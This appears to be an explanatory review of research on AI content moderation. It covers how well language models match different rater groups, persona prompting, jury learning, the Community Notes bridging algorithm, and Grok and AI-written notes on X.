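| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
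| Men who chose it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women who chose it | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of men at or below it | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of women at or below it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference between the shares | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the five ratings are scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups have a mean of 0.375. But the men all chose the second or third rating, while the women's ratings ranged from the lowest to the highest.

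The earth mover's distance measures this difference in shape. It treats each group's ratings as a pile of earth spread along the scale, and counts how much earth has to move, and how many steps, to turn one pile into the other. This equals the sum of the differences in the last row:

distance = 0.50 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.0

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, when everyone in one group chooses 1 and everyone in the other chooses 5. Dividing by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match:

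similarity = 1 − 1.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A measure that ignored the order of the ratings would treat confusing 1 with 2 as just as serious as confusing 1 with 5. The example has only four people in each group, so it shows how the calculation works but gives little evidence about men and women in general.

### Which raters do models match by default?

Occhipinti and colleagues used this score to compare people's ratings with those of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue a text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned, which means their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and answer questions.

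The human ratings came from 971 people, who had judged how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, how intimate 1,992 tweets were and how polite 3,718 work emails were. The researchers gave each model a text and the five possible answers, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers as the model's own soft label.

Without a persona, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated raters better than those with less education. They matched men and women about equally well. The gap in how well they matched White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for the base models and 0.047 for the instruction-tuned ones. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step.

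The sizes of these gaps are unreliable because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a distribution of several. When the researchers kept just one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few of the base models' gaps reversed. But every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better than Black raters.

The pattern was also weaker on offensiveness, the task most like moderation. There, only nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black ones, with an average gap of 0.023. Nine of the twelve were closest to raters who had not gone beyond high school. "White and college-educated" therefore describes the models' average over the three tasks better than their judgements of offensive comments.

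### Telling a model to judge as someone else

In persona prompting, the prompt tells the model to judge as a member of a named group would. Occhipinti and colleagues added a line to the prompt that gave the model a race, gender, age or level of education, or two of these, and checked whether its ratings moved closer to those of people with the same traits.

Personas improved the average match with raters for ten of the eleven base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero. But the effect varied by group. Personas improved the match with White raters and men, and worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. The match also worsened with people with graduate degrees, so the split does not follow majority and minority status exactly.

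The losses in similarity were largest on offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model to judge as a Black person lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. For Black women the loss was 0.087, the largest in the study. No minority persona lowered similarity on the politeness task.

The next table helps to explain why. It shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average of all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the matching persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. If a persona represented its group accurately, the two numbers would be similar.

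| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but models given a Black persona exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were close to the average, yet models told to judge as a woman rated the comments noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a persona elicits a stereotype of the group instead of its actual judgement. The more a persona raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the less closely they matched the human ratings, with a correlation of −0.93.

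Some of the improvements were accidental. Models rated the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average against 0.58), and most personas raised the models' ratings. This brought the ratings closer to people's answers even when the group named in the persona rated the emails as less polite than average.

Instruction tuning may have caused the uneven effect, since personas brought the base models closer to every group. But developers change many things at once during this training, so it isn't clear from the comparison which change matters. Larger models matched people better overall, but personas didn't help them more than they helped smaller models. The strongest commercial models are much more capable than any of these and may behave differently. However, when other researchers tested two commercial models earlier, those models were also furthest from Black raters.

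The wording of a persona also matters, but its effects vary. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models describe themselves and answer survey questions as members of different groups. The models produced fewer stereotypes and more realistic survey answers when the prompt presented the persona as an interview in which the model had already stated its race and gender. When Occhipinti and colleagues tried a similar format, the instruction-tuned models did worse, and on average personas moved their ratings further from those of all sixteen groups. The base models hardly changed, and personas still brought their ratings closer to those of every group. A wording that helps an instruction-tuned model answer survey questions may therefore make its ratings of comments worse. Only a comparison with ratings from real members of the group can show whether it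 does.

Using many different personas may not produce rare opinions either. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, had models write book reviews as a wide range of invented people, and less common views were still under-represented.

### Does this apply to misinformation?

Offensiveness, intimacy and politeness all concern how a text strikes a reader. Judging what a comment implies, or how much harm it could do, is similar, so models may well match the same groups' judgements more closely. But a verdict on a factual claim should not depend on the race or education of the person giving it.

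Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested personas using three surveys on misinformation, two American and one South Korean. The surveys had asked 1,571 people in total whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. The researchers gave language models each person's profile, including age, politics, trust in science and the people they talked to, and asked the models to answer as that person.

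The simulated answers were moderately correlated with the real ones but far too predictable. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. The models also overstated the link between believing a claim and being willing to share it. In the survey on climate change, the correlation between the two was 0.42 for people and 0.96 for the models.

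The models relied too heavily on people's trust in science, political leaning and use of social media. They largely ignored whom people talked to, though this mattered in the real answers. A model told to judge as a conservative or a liberal would probably answer like an unusually consistent partisan. This is an inference, because the study asked whether people believed claims and would share them, not whether a platform should flag them.

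### Can a model tell when people disagree?

If a model could recognise contested comments, a platform could send them to people instead of automatically choosing a side. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this ability in four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their work is part of research on human label variation, which treats disagreement between raters as information rather than error. They used four collections of online posts and comments that people had rated for hate speech, acceptability, offensiveness or violence.

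Encouragingly, the models were less certain about comments that raters disagreed on. But when models chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones. As in the Bristol study, high confidence may therefore make some of a model's strangest decisions harder to spot.

Some of these labels may have been reasonable. In three of the collections, each item had only five or six raters on average, so another rater might have chosen the same label as the model.

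Lai and colleagues also report that the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, but the evidence is weak. About 36 of the 169 men in that group were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. If the models had been equally close to every group, the number would have been about 42, and the difference could easily be chance. The result was almost identical for all four models, but this adds little because each comparison used the same raters. In a comparison based only on the raters' own dataset, these men were the least similar group for two of the four models.

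### "Lowest common denominator" moderation

Minority views can also be lost before anyone labels a comment, when a platform decides which rules to automate. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six workshops held in 2022 with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Participants said that automated systems work reliably only on content that most people judge alike. According to one participant, platforms therefore tend to remove universally condemned content, such as racial slurs, and either ignore the grey areas or let communities handle them.

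Another participant said that automated tools "flatten behaviors" and miss local context. A volunteer moderator gave the example of a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Removing the word everywhere would impose American manners on Australians, but many readers elsewhere find it misogynistic.

The participants did not think platforms should defer to every group. One asked whether a platform should listen to users who see nothing wrong with child sexual abuse material. Others pointed out that users need consistent rules, which are hard to reconcile with norms that differ between communities. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, so the workshops left out many of the people whose views they discussed.

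The workshops took place before platforms began to rely on large language models, which can at least be given a community's rules in the prompt. Professionals in a more recent study, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), still warned that these models would need to handle many languages, cultural context and coded expressions. The study suggests that the industry could build shared test sets, for example of hate speech, to check models' decisions. If such a test set records only one correct answer per comment, the models that best reproduce the majority's judgement will score highest.

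## Can minority views be given weight without treating facts as opinions?

Labelling comments by majority vote can erase a minority's objections, and a model told to judge as a member of that minority often gives a stereotyped answer. Researchers have tried four other ways to give minority views weight. A platform can choose which raters a model imitates, predict each rater's answer separately, give the model explanations written by the affected community, or publish a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other approve it. These methods can improve judgements about what a comment means and how much harm it does, but they cannot establish whether a claim is true.

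### Choosing the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, replace the majority vote with a jury whose make-up the operator chooses. Their training data contained 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated the toxicity of each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and 17,280 people had taken part. The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a comment, from the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. Film services predict subscribers' ratings in much the same way, except that here nobody has yet rated the new comment.
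2. The operator fills twelve seats by race, gender, politics or any other trait in the data, for example by reserving four seats for women.
3. For each new comment, the software draws 100 juries at random from the real raters who fit that description. It predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

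In the earlier example of a comment about a religious minority, all 20 raters from that minority objected, along with 8 of the other 80. If everyone who objects scores the comment 3 and everyone else scores it 0, twelve jurors drawn at random would include 3.4 objectors on average and give a mean score of 0.84, so the comment would pass. Reserving four seats for the minority raises the expected number of objectors to 4.8 and the mean to 1.2, so the verdict is "toxic". Most jurors still don't object, but averaging takes account of how strongly the others do. In a yes-or-no vote, the minority would need six of the twelve seats for the same verdict.

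The jury model's predictions were fairly accurate. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that used only each rater's groups missed by 0.81, and the full model, which also used information about the individual, missed by 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information about individuals. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

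Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and 16 gave usable answers. The raters in the original data were 74% White, but non-White jurors held roughly three-quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share in the data. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more contested, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

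The 13.6% figure measures how many verdicts changed, not whether they improved, and the moderators' choices may not account for all of the change. The jury model predicted the average score of ten real raters more accurately than the standard classifier did (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so some verdicts probably changed because the model was better. Comparing the moderators' juries with random juries from the same model would separate the two causes.

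Jury learning also gives the operator a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could pick racist jurors or use a jury to dodge blame for a decision, and they recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries. The software can help outsiders check a verdict by finding the smallest change to the jury that would reverse it. But the method can't represent people who never rated anything. Even with 17,280 raters, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the jury seats because the data contained too few people with the requested combination of traits. Collecting data on those traits, which may include sexuality or religion, also puts the raters' privacy at risk.

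### Predicting each rater's answer

Other researchers use language models to predict individual raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the main competition for this work, Learning With Disagreements. Fifteen teams competed on two tasks, predicting how a particular person would label a text and predicting the full spread of labels, called the soft label. The texts were labelled for irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. None concerned misinformation, but a moderation system has to recognise irony and sarcasm to know what a commenter is claiming.

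Sorensen and Choi (2025) won both tasks with the system they describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary, then on the competition's data. To predict a rater's answer, the system puts as many of that rater's past answers as will fit into the prompt, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm, followed by the new text. It averages the predictions across raters to produce the soft label.

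Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), the runners-up with *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did no extra training. They showed GPT-4o ten past answers from each rater and asked it to predict that rater's next answer. The table gives the errors on the two larger collections, and lower errors are better. The irony column shows the share of wrong labels, and the sarcasm column shows the average distance from the rater's score as a share of the scale.

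| | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Ignatev and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.172 |
| Sorensen and Choi, full system | 0.289 | 0.156 |
| The same, without demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 |
| The same, with only one past answer | 0.305 | 0.185 |
| The same, without either round of training | 0.336 | 0.192 |

Removing the raters' age, gender and other details made little difference, but removing most of their past answers made a clear one. This fits the poor results of persona prompting. A model given only the fact that a rater is a woman has to rely on assumptions about what women think, without the evidence of her own views that thirty of her answers would provide.

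The gain on irony was still small. The winning system made 289 errors per 1,000 labels, compared with 316 for a rule that ignores the text, and no other team beat that rule by a statistically significant margin.

*Bridging the Gap* (2025) seems to contradict these results. In it, Muscato, Li and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hate speech, offensive language and abuse, and found them poor at reproducing disagreement, even with examples in the prompt. When asked for the spread of raters' answers, the models tended to give the same few splits, such as 90% to 10%, whatever the text. When asked for each rater's label, they often made all the raters agree. The human raters had disagreed much more. In one of the three collections, all five agreed on only 42% of tweets.

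Sorensen and Choi showed the model many answers from one person and asked it to predict that person's next answer. Muscato and colleagues instead showed it one example of each label, drawn from other texts, and asked about the whole crowd, so their prompt gave the model no information about individual raters.

The strength of the model also matters. When Ignatev and colleagues gave ten past answers to Claude Haiku 3.5 and to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, both did worse on irony than a baseline that always chose the most common label. The table shows the same for Sorensen and Choi's model before its extra training. So past answers help, but not enough to make up for a weak model. All of these models are far weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do much better.

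Both sides of the apparent conflict also found the same weakness. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that their models often predicted unanimity on texts that look straightforward but that people read differently. In one exchange, a user reminisces about when a few old Indian coins could feed a person, and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters took the reply as ironic. A platform that relied on predicted disagreement to choose comments for human review would miss cases like this.

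Muscato and colleagues estimated disagreement among raters by asking the model for a single label and reading the probability it assigned to that label. This came closer to the actual spread of the raters' labels than asking the model to write out the spread, but it works only if the operator can see the model's probabilities.

Every rater in the LeWiDi tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system can predict a new rater's labels. To use rater-level prediction, a platform would need a panel whose members have already labelled some comments, including members of the groups it wants to hear from.

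The people these methods are meant to protect may be the hardest to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater one standard deviation more dissenting than average had a mean squared error about 0.4 higher, enough to turn a one-point miss into a miss of nearly 1.2 points. Raters who had given fewer answers were not significantly harder to predict, so collecting more answers from dissenters may not close the gap. Some dissenters may have rated carelessly, which no algorithm could predict. The study did not include language models because in early trials they were expensive and performed no better.

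### Reading what the community wrote

A model can also judge a comment after reading the affected community's own explanations. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Mod-Guide*, for Bangladesh. They recruited 11 members of the Hindu minority and 11 Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous group. Over a month in late 2024, the participants used private Facebook and WhatsApp groups to share posts they found insensitive but the majority tended to see as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each post, drawing on scripture, documents on Indigenous rights and their own experience. This produced 132 examples with explanations.

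Mod-Guide retrieves the two passages in this collection that are closest in meaning to a user's comment and gives them to GPT-4 along with the comment. The user also chooses whether the model acts as a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector of minorities. The model then explains in Bengali whether and why the comment might hurt people, and in most roles it also suggests better wording. The community can add examples without retraining the model, and readers can trace an answer to the passages behind it.

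One test comment told people who want the army out of the Chittagong hills, where most Chakma live, that they don't know how little they know. On its own, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or culturally insensitive in it. When given the community's material, it called the comment dismissive and condescending and suggested an invitation to discuss the issue. An expert on Indigenous rights who reviewed both answers thought the second answer was more accurate.

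The expert also found a post whose abuse of women both versions missed. It used *upojati* ("sub-nation"), a word for Indigenous people that many of them find offensive, and a vulgar abbreviation aimed at Indigenous women. The model flagged *upojati* but not the abbreviation.

The evaluation was small. Two experts, one from each community, reviewed answers to ten randomly chosen posts. Fifteen users chose which role gave the most useful feedback. Their choices varied with ethnicity but not with religion, though fifteen people are too few to confirm either finding. The researchers also showed that retrieval changed the model's answers, but this does not mean the answers improved.

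A bigger problem is that the evaluation used posts from the system's own collection. The system could therefore retrieve the community's explanation of the very post it was judging, much as models could copy PolitiFact's verdicts when they had its articles. The evaluation also reports no precision or recall, and it included no harmless comments, so a system that called every remark about Hindus or Chakma insensitive would have done well.

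False alarms would be a serious risk on a live platform. The comment about the army is condescending, but it is an ordinary contribution to a political argument. A platform that removed it would be taking sides, so feedback suits it better than removal. Mod-Guide is good evidence that a community's explanations can reveal a meaning the model misses, but it does not yet show that the system can moderate.

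### Requiring approval from both camps

Bridging doesn't try to predict anyone's view of a comment. It publishes a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Community Notes, the system for user-written corrections on X, works this way, and *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes across languages, reports that Meta uses bridging too. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software fits this formula to the ratings:

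predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

Here *μ* is an overall mean for all ratings, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous rater *u* tends to be, and *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful note *n* is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub>, are positions on a single line. If they lie on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they lie on opposite sides, it lowers it. Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It works out the positions from who rates which notes alike, by choosing the numbers that minimise the following sum over all ratings:

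(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*i*<sub>u</sub>² + *i*<sub>n</sub>² + *μ*²) + 0.03 × (*f*<sub>u</sub>² + *f*<sub>n</sub>²)

The last two terms penalise large numbers, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The software therefore attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint, and only the rest to the note itself.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them belong to a camp at −1 on the line and twenty to a camp at +1. The overall mean is 0.30, and all raters are equally generous. Leaving the penalties aside for a moment, the fit gives these results:

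| | Note liked by one camp | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger camp | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All helpful ratings | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*<sub>n</sub> | −0.50 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, *i*<sub>n</sub> | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for the smaller, which matches the ratings exactly. This note would win a simple vote, but bridging ranks the other note higher.

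X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Anything in between "needs more ratings". Those were the thresholds in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), from November, gives the same ones for the main part of the current system. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), also from November, confirms the 0.40 and works out what the penalty does to it. The effect is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

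helpfulness after penalty = helpfulness before penalty × *k* ÷ (*k* + 9)

where *k* is the number of ratings. The note that both camps liked scores 0.45 before the penalty, so it needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40. With 100 ratings it reaches 0.41 and appears. A better note, at 0.60, would need only 18.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by a simple rule that 84% of ratings must be helpful. The researchers also used the first survey to help choose the algorithm, so it may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a second survey with new notes, the reduction was 26%.

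### Why a small group gains little from bridging

Bridging protects the smaller of two political camps because a note needs support from both. It does much less for a group whose concerns don't follow the political divide. Suppose five of the 100 raters belong to a religious minority and are spread evenly across the two camps. All five reject a note that repeats a stereotype about their religion, but 90 of the other 95 find it helpful. The note's helpfulness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, or 0.55 after the penalty, so X publishes it. The score would have been 0.60 if all five had approved. Their unanimous objection lowers it by only 0.05 because the software has no scale that separates them from the other raters.

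In 2022, the designers tried adding a second line, but it only reduced the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one line and expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. They had about 3,300 usable raters then, and there are now about 1.5 million, yet *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that every scoring model in the live system still uses a single line. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those where raters also agreed along a second line, compared with 11.7% of those where they disagreed most along it.

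A second line would help some of these notes. For example, it might separate people who live in a region from people who don't. If 20 of 100 raters are locals, and all 20 find a note helpful along with 40 of the other 80, the note has 60% approval. The current system gives it a helpfulness of 0.30, too low to publish. With a second line, the software would attribute the difference between the groups to where raters live and start from the midpoint of their approval rates, 100% and 50%. That gives 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, enough to publish after 100 ratings. A group of five raters in a hundred would probably still not get its own line, since the software picks the lines that explain the most ratings.

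Because bridging measures approval, it also hides a correct note if one camp rejects it, and organised groups can exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note was rated "helpful" about three hours after it was proposed. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the channel caused this, but journalists found at least twenty other cases in which that channel or another made such requests.

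### Should minority views affect verdicts on facts?

Many people would let minority views influence judgements about meaning and harm but not about facts. If a jury decided facts, an operator could fill it with people who distrust vaccines and get a verdict that vaccines don't work. A user whose comment was wrongly labelled false also couldn't win an appeal by producing evidence.

The survey by Wojcik and colleagues suggests that people can separate the two kinds of question if asked each one separately. Seeing a note made readers less likely to agree with a post's main claim, but had no detectable effect on whether they called the post "accurate". The researchers speculate that some readers reject the specific claim but still feel the post expresses a larger truth. A platform that asks raters whether a comment is accurate may therefore be collecting opinions without realising it.

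Critics reply that official evidence often leaves out what a minority knows. In April 2014, Flint, a majority-Black city in Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River. Residents complained that the water was discoloured and making them ill. State officials insisted it was safe, and in July 2015 a spokesman told people worried about lead that they could relax. That September, the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that more young children had high levels of lead in their blood than before the switch. Officials disputed this at first and then accepted it. If a resident had written "The water is poisoning our kids" in July 2015, a system that retrieved official statements would probably have called the claim false.

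Das and colleagues draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which a group struggles to understand its experience or explain it to others because the majority's concepts do not cover it. A system that learns from the majority's documents can repeat that injustice on a large scale.

The first side can accept everything about Flint and still hold that juries shouldn't decide questions of fact. The residents were right because there was lead in the water, and blood tests showed it. Their testimony was a strong reason to test, but no vote could have replaced the tests. Sincere testimony can also be wrong. Many parents have reported that their children's autism began after a measles vaccination, but large studies have found no link. Moderators who simply believed witnesses would have been right about Flint, but they would also have accepted a false claim about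 the vaccine.

A harder problem for this side is that somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to call a claim false, and the answer depends on which mistake would be worse. In Flint, wrongly silencing the residents was far more dangerous than letting a false alarm stand. The verdict therefore includes a value judgement, and the people who would drink the water have the strongest claim to influence it. A system can avoid most of this problem by answering "undecidable" when the only evidence comes from the body that the comment accuses, but somebody still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to change that answer.

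Choosing which claims to check is also a value judgement, because what is worth checking depends on the audience. Das and colleagues note that rumours about religious insults on social media have fuelled attacks on Hindus in Bangladesh. A platform that ranked claims by their national reach could overlook such a rumour while it was still confined to one town. A platform could also check one group's claims much more often than another's, and that group would then receive more flags even if every verdict were correct.

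These arguments support giving minorities a say in which claims a system checks, what evidence it searches for and how high its confidence must be before it acts, but not letting anyone vote on what the evidence shows. However, a community is the best source on some facts, such as which words its members find offensive. If someone comments that no Indigenous person minds being called *upojati*, Indigenous people's own statements show that the claim is false.

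## What happens when a model answers a false claim instead of removing it?

When a platform answers a false claim, the comment stays up with a correction beside it. On X, the chatbot Grok replies in a thread when a user tags it, and other models write Community Notes, which X shows only after enough human raters approve them. Grok is quick, but few people see its replies. Notes reach far more readers, but they often take hours to appear and almost never appear under comments. A model's corrections can make readers' beliefs more accurate, but wrong corrections do harm.

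### Asking Grok

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first twelve weeks in X threads, from March to May 2025. Users asked for information in 36.6% of requests, asked whether something was true in 17.8%, tried to draw Grok into a debate in 12.5%, and wanted a joke in 9.9%. Over half of the requests were in languages other than English. Most users (76.8%) asked only once, so many may have been trying Grok out.

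Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply, but when people wanted to verify a post, the median request came six hours after the post appeared. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. Some replies under popular posts must have got much more attention, but a typical reply informed few people besides the one who asked.

The requests covered 69,157 different posts. Volunteers had written a Community Note on 4.9% of these, and raters had approved 18.8% of the notes. Approved notes took a median of 21 hours to appear after the post, and in 85.7% of these cases somebody had already asked Grok. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get an approved note. Bobek and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such questions to find posts that need checking, and by June 2026 X was doing so.

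Asking a bot to correct a false claim may also spare people abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected false claims on five subjects, including vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 corrections in users' own words drew at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 that called on Grok.

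The design probably exaggerates the difference. Simply asking Grok "is this true?" could count as a correction, and asking a question is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. The sample also included only corrections that received at least one reply. If Grok's answer counted as that reply, some corrections addressed to Grok may have had no human response.

### Doubts about true posts

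Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the questions that users put to Grok in January and February 2026 with phrases such as "is this true". After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 posts remained. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and called 51.4% true.

Grok makes mistakes, and it agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 58% of the time in the latest comparison. But using a Perplexity model's judgements of a sample as the standard gave almost the same share of true posts, 50.2%. Some users were mocking the poster and had no real question, but leaving out the questions that a language model classed as insincere raised the share only to 53.2%.

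So people seem to doubt true posts about as often as false ones. Community Notes can't help people who doubt true posts, because under its rules X doesn't publicly show notes saying that a post is not misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and 60.6% of the ratings on them were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Grok can reassure someone who doubts a true post, but other readers will probably never see its reply.

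Only 968 of the 29,294 posts (3.3%) showed a note, and even among posts that Grok called false, only 7.0% did. Grok answered 30,390 questions about the 29,294 posts. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok's median answer took 59 seconds. Grok's answers were often hard to check, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

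Coverage was far worse for comments. Another 5,384 of the doubted posts were replies in other people's threads, and only one of them showed a note. At the rate for top-level posts, about 178 of these replies would have shown one.

One likely reason is that X can't show a note until it has around ten ratings, and few raters see any particular comment. X's systems for AI writers also favour prominent posts. A publisher or platform that wants to correct false claims in comment sections therefore can't rely on a system like Community Notes, and would need to reply in the thread.

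### How a model gets a note onto X

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for X, proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from the people who approve it, whoever wrote it.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules. They work on Community Notes at X's parent company. A new writer first submits 50 trial notes, and software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive and that they address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

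hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes counted

The number of notes a bot may write each day depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that X has shown minus the number that raters have rejected, divided by its total counted notes. The total leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict yet. For example, a bot with 200 counted notes, of which X has shown 26 and raters have rejected 6, has a hit rate of 10% and may write 50 notes a day. If X had shown 46, with the same 6 rejected, the hit rate would be 20% and the bot could write 500 notes a day, the maximum.

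The bots can write notes only on posts that X offers them. These are posts that users have requested a note on or asked Grok about. Writers with better records get larger and less certain selections. Even the largest selection, about 24,000 posts a day, accounts for only 8.1% of all views on X.

### The MIT field trial

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they did not seem misleading, and for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

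The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On X's scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), raters at the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and the model's notes about 0.10 more.

The study's main formula for the model's advantage uses *v*, the rater's viewpoint as X's bridging software estimates it, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

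advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × *v* − 0.190 × *v*²

The advantage is 0.10 at −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5. It reaches zero at about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left. Beyond those points the formula predicts that raters prefer human notes, though a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends.

The model's notes had higher simple averages among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, and Li and Bakker conclude that they did better across the political spectrum. In a version of the analysis that treats these as three groups, however, the advantage is 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning raters but 0.01 for right-leaning ones, and the 0.01 could be due to chance. The weaker result on the right matters because X shows a note only if people on both sides approve it. It may be weaker because the model cited Reuters and the BBC about four times as often as human writers did, but the study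 did not test this.

X also showed a smaller share of the model's notes than of the human notes (13.07% against 18.02%), although raters rejected a smaller share of them too (1.12% against 4.13%). Much of the gap in display probably comes from timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had reported it, and on posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of theirs before the model's note arrived. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median model note 22.

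X's penalty on notes with few ratings then puts the model at a disadvantage. If two equally good notes would both score 0.50 without the penalty, one with 51 ratings scores 0.43, which is enough for X to show it, while one with 22 ratings scores 0.35 and stays hidden.

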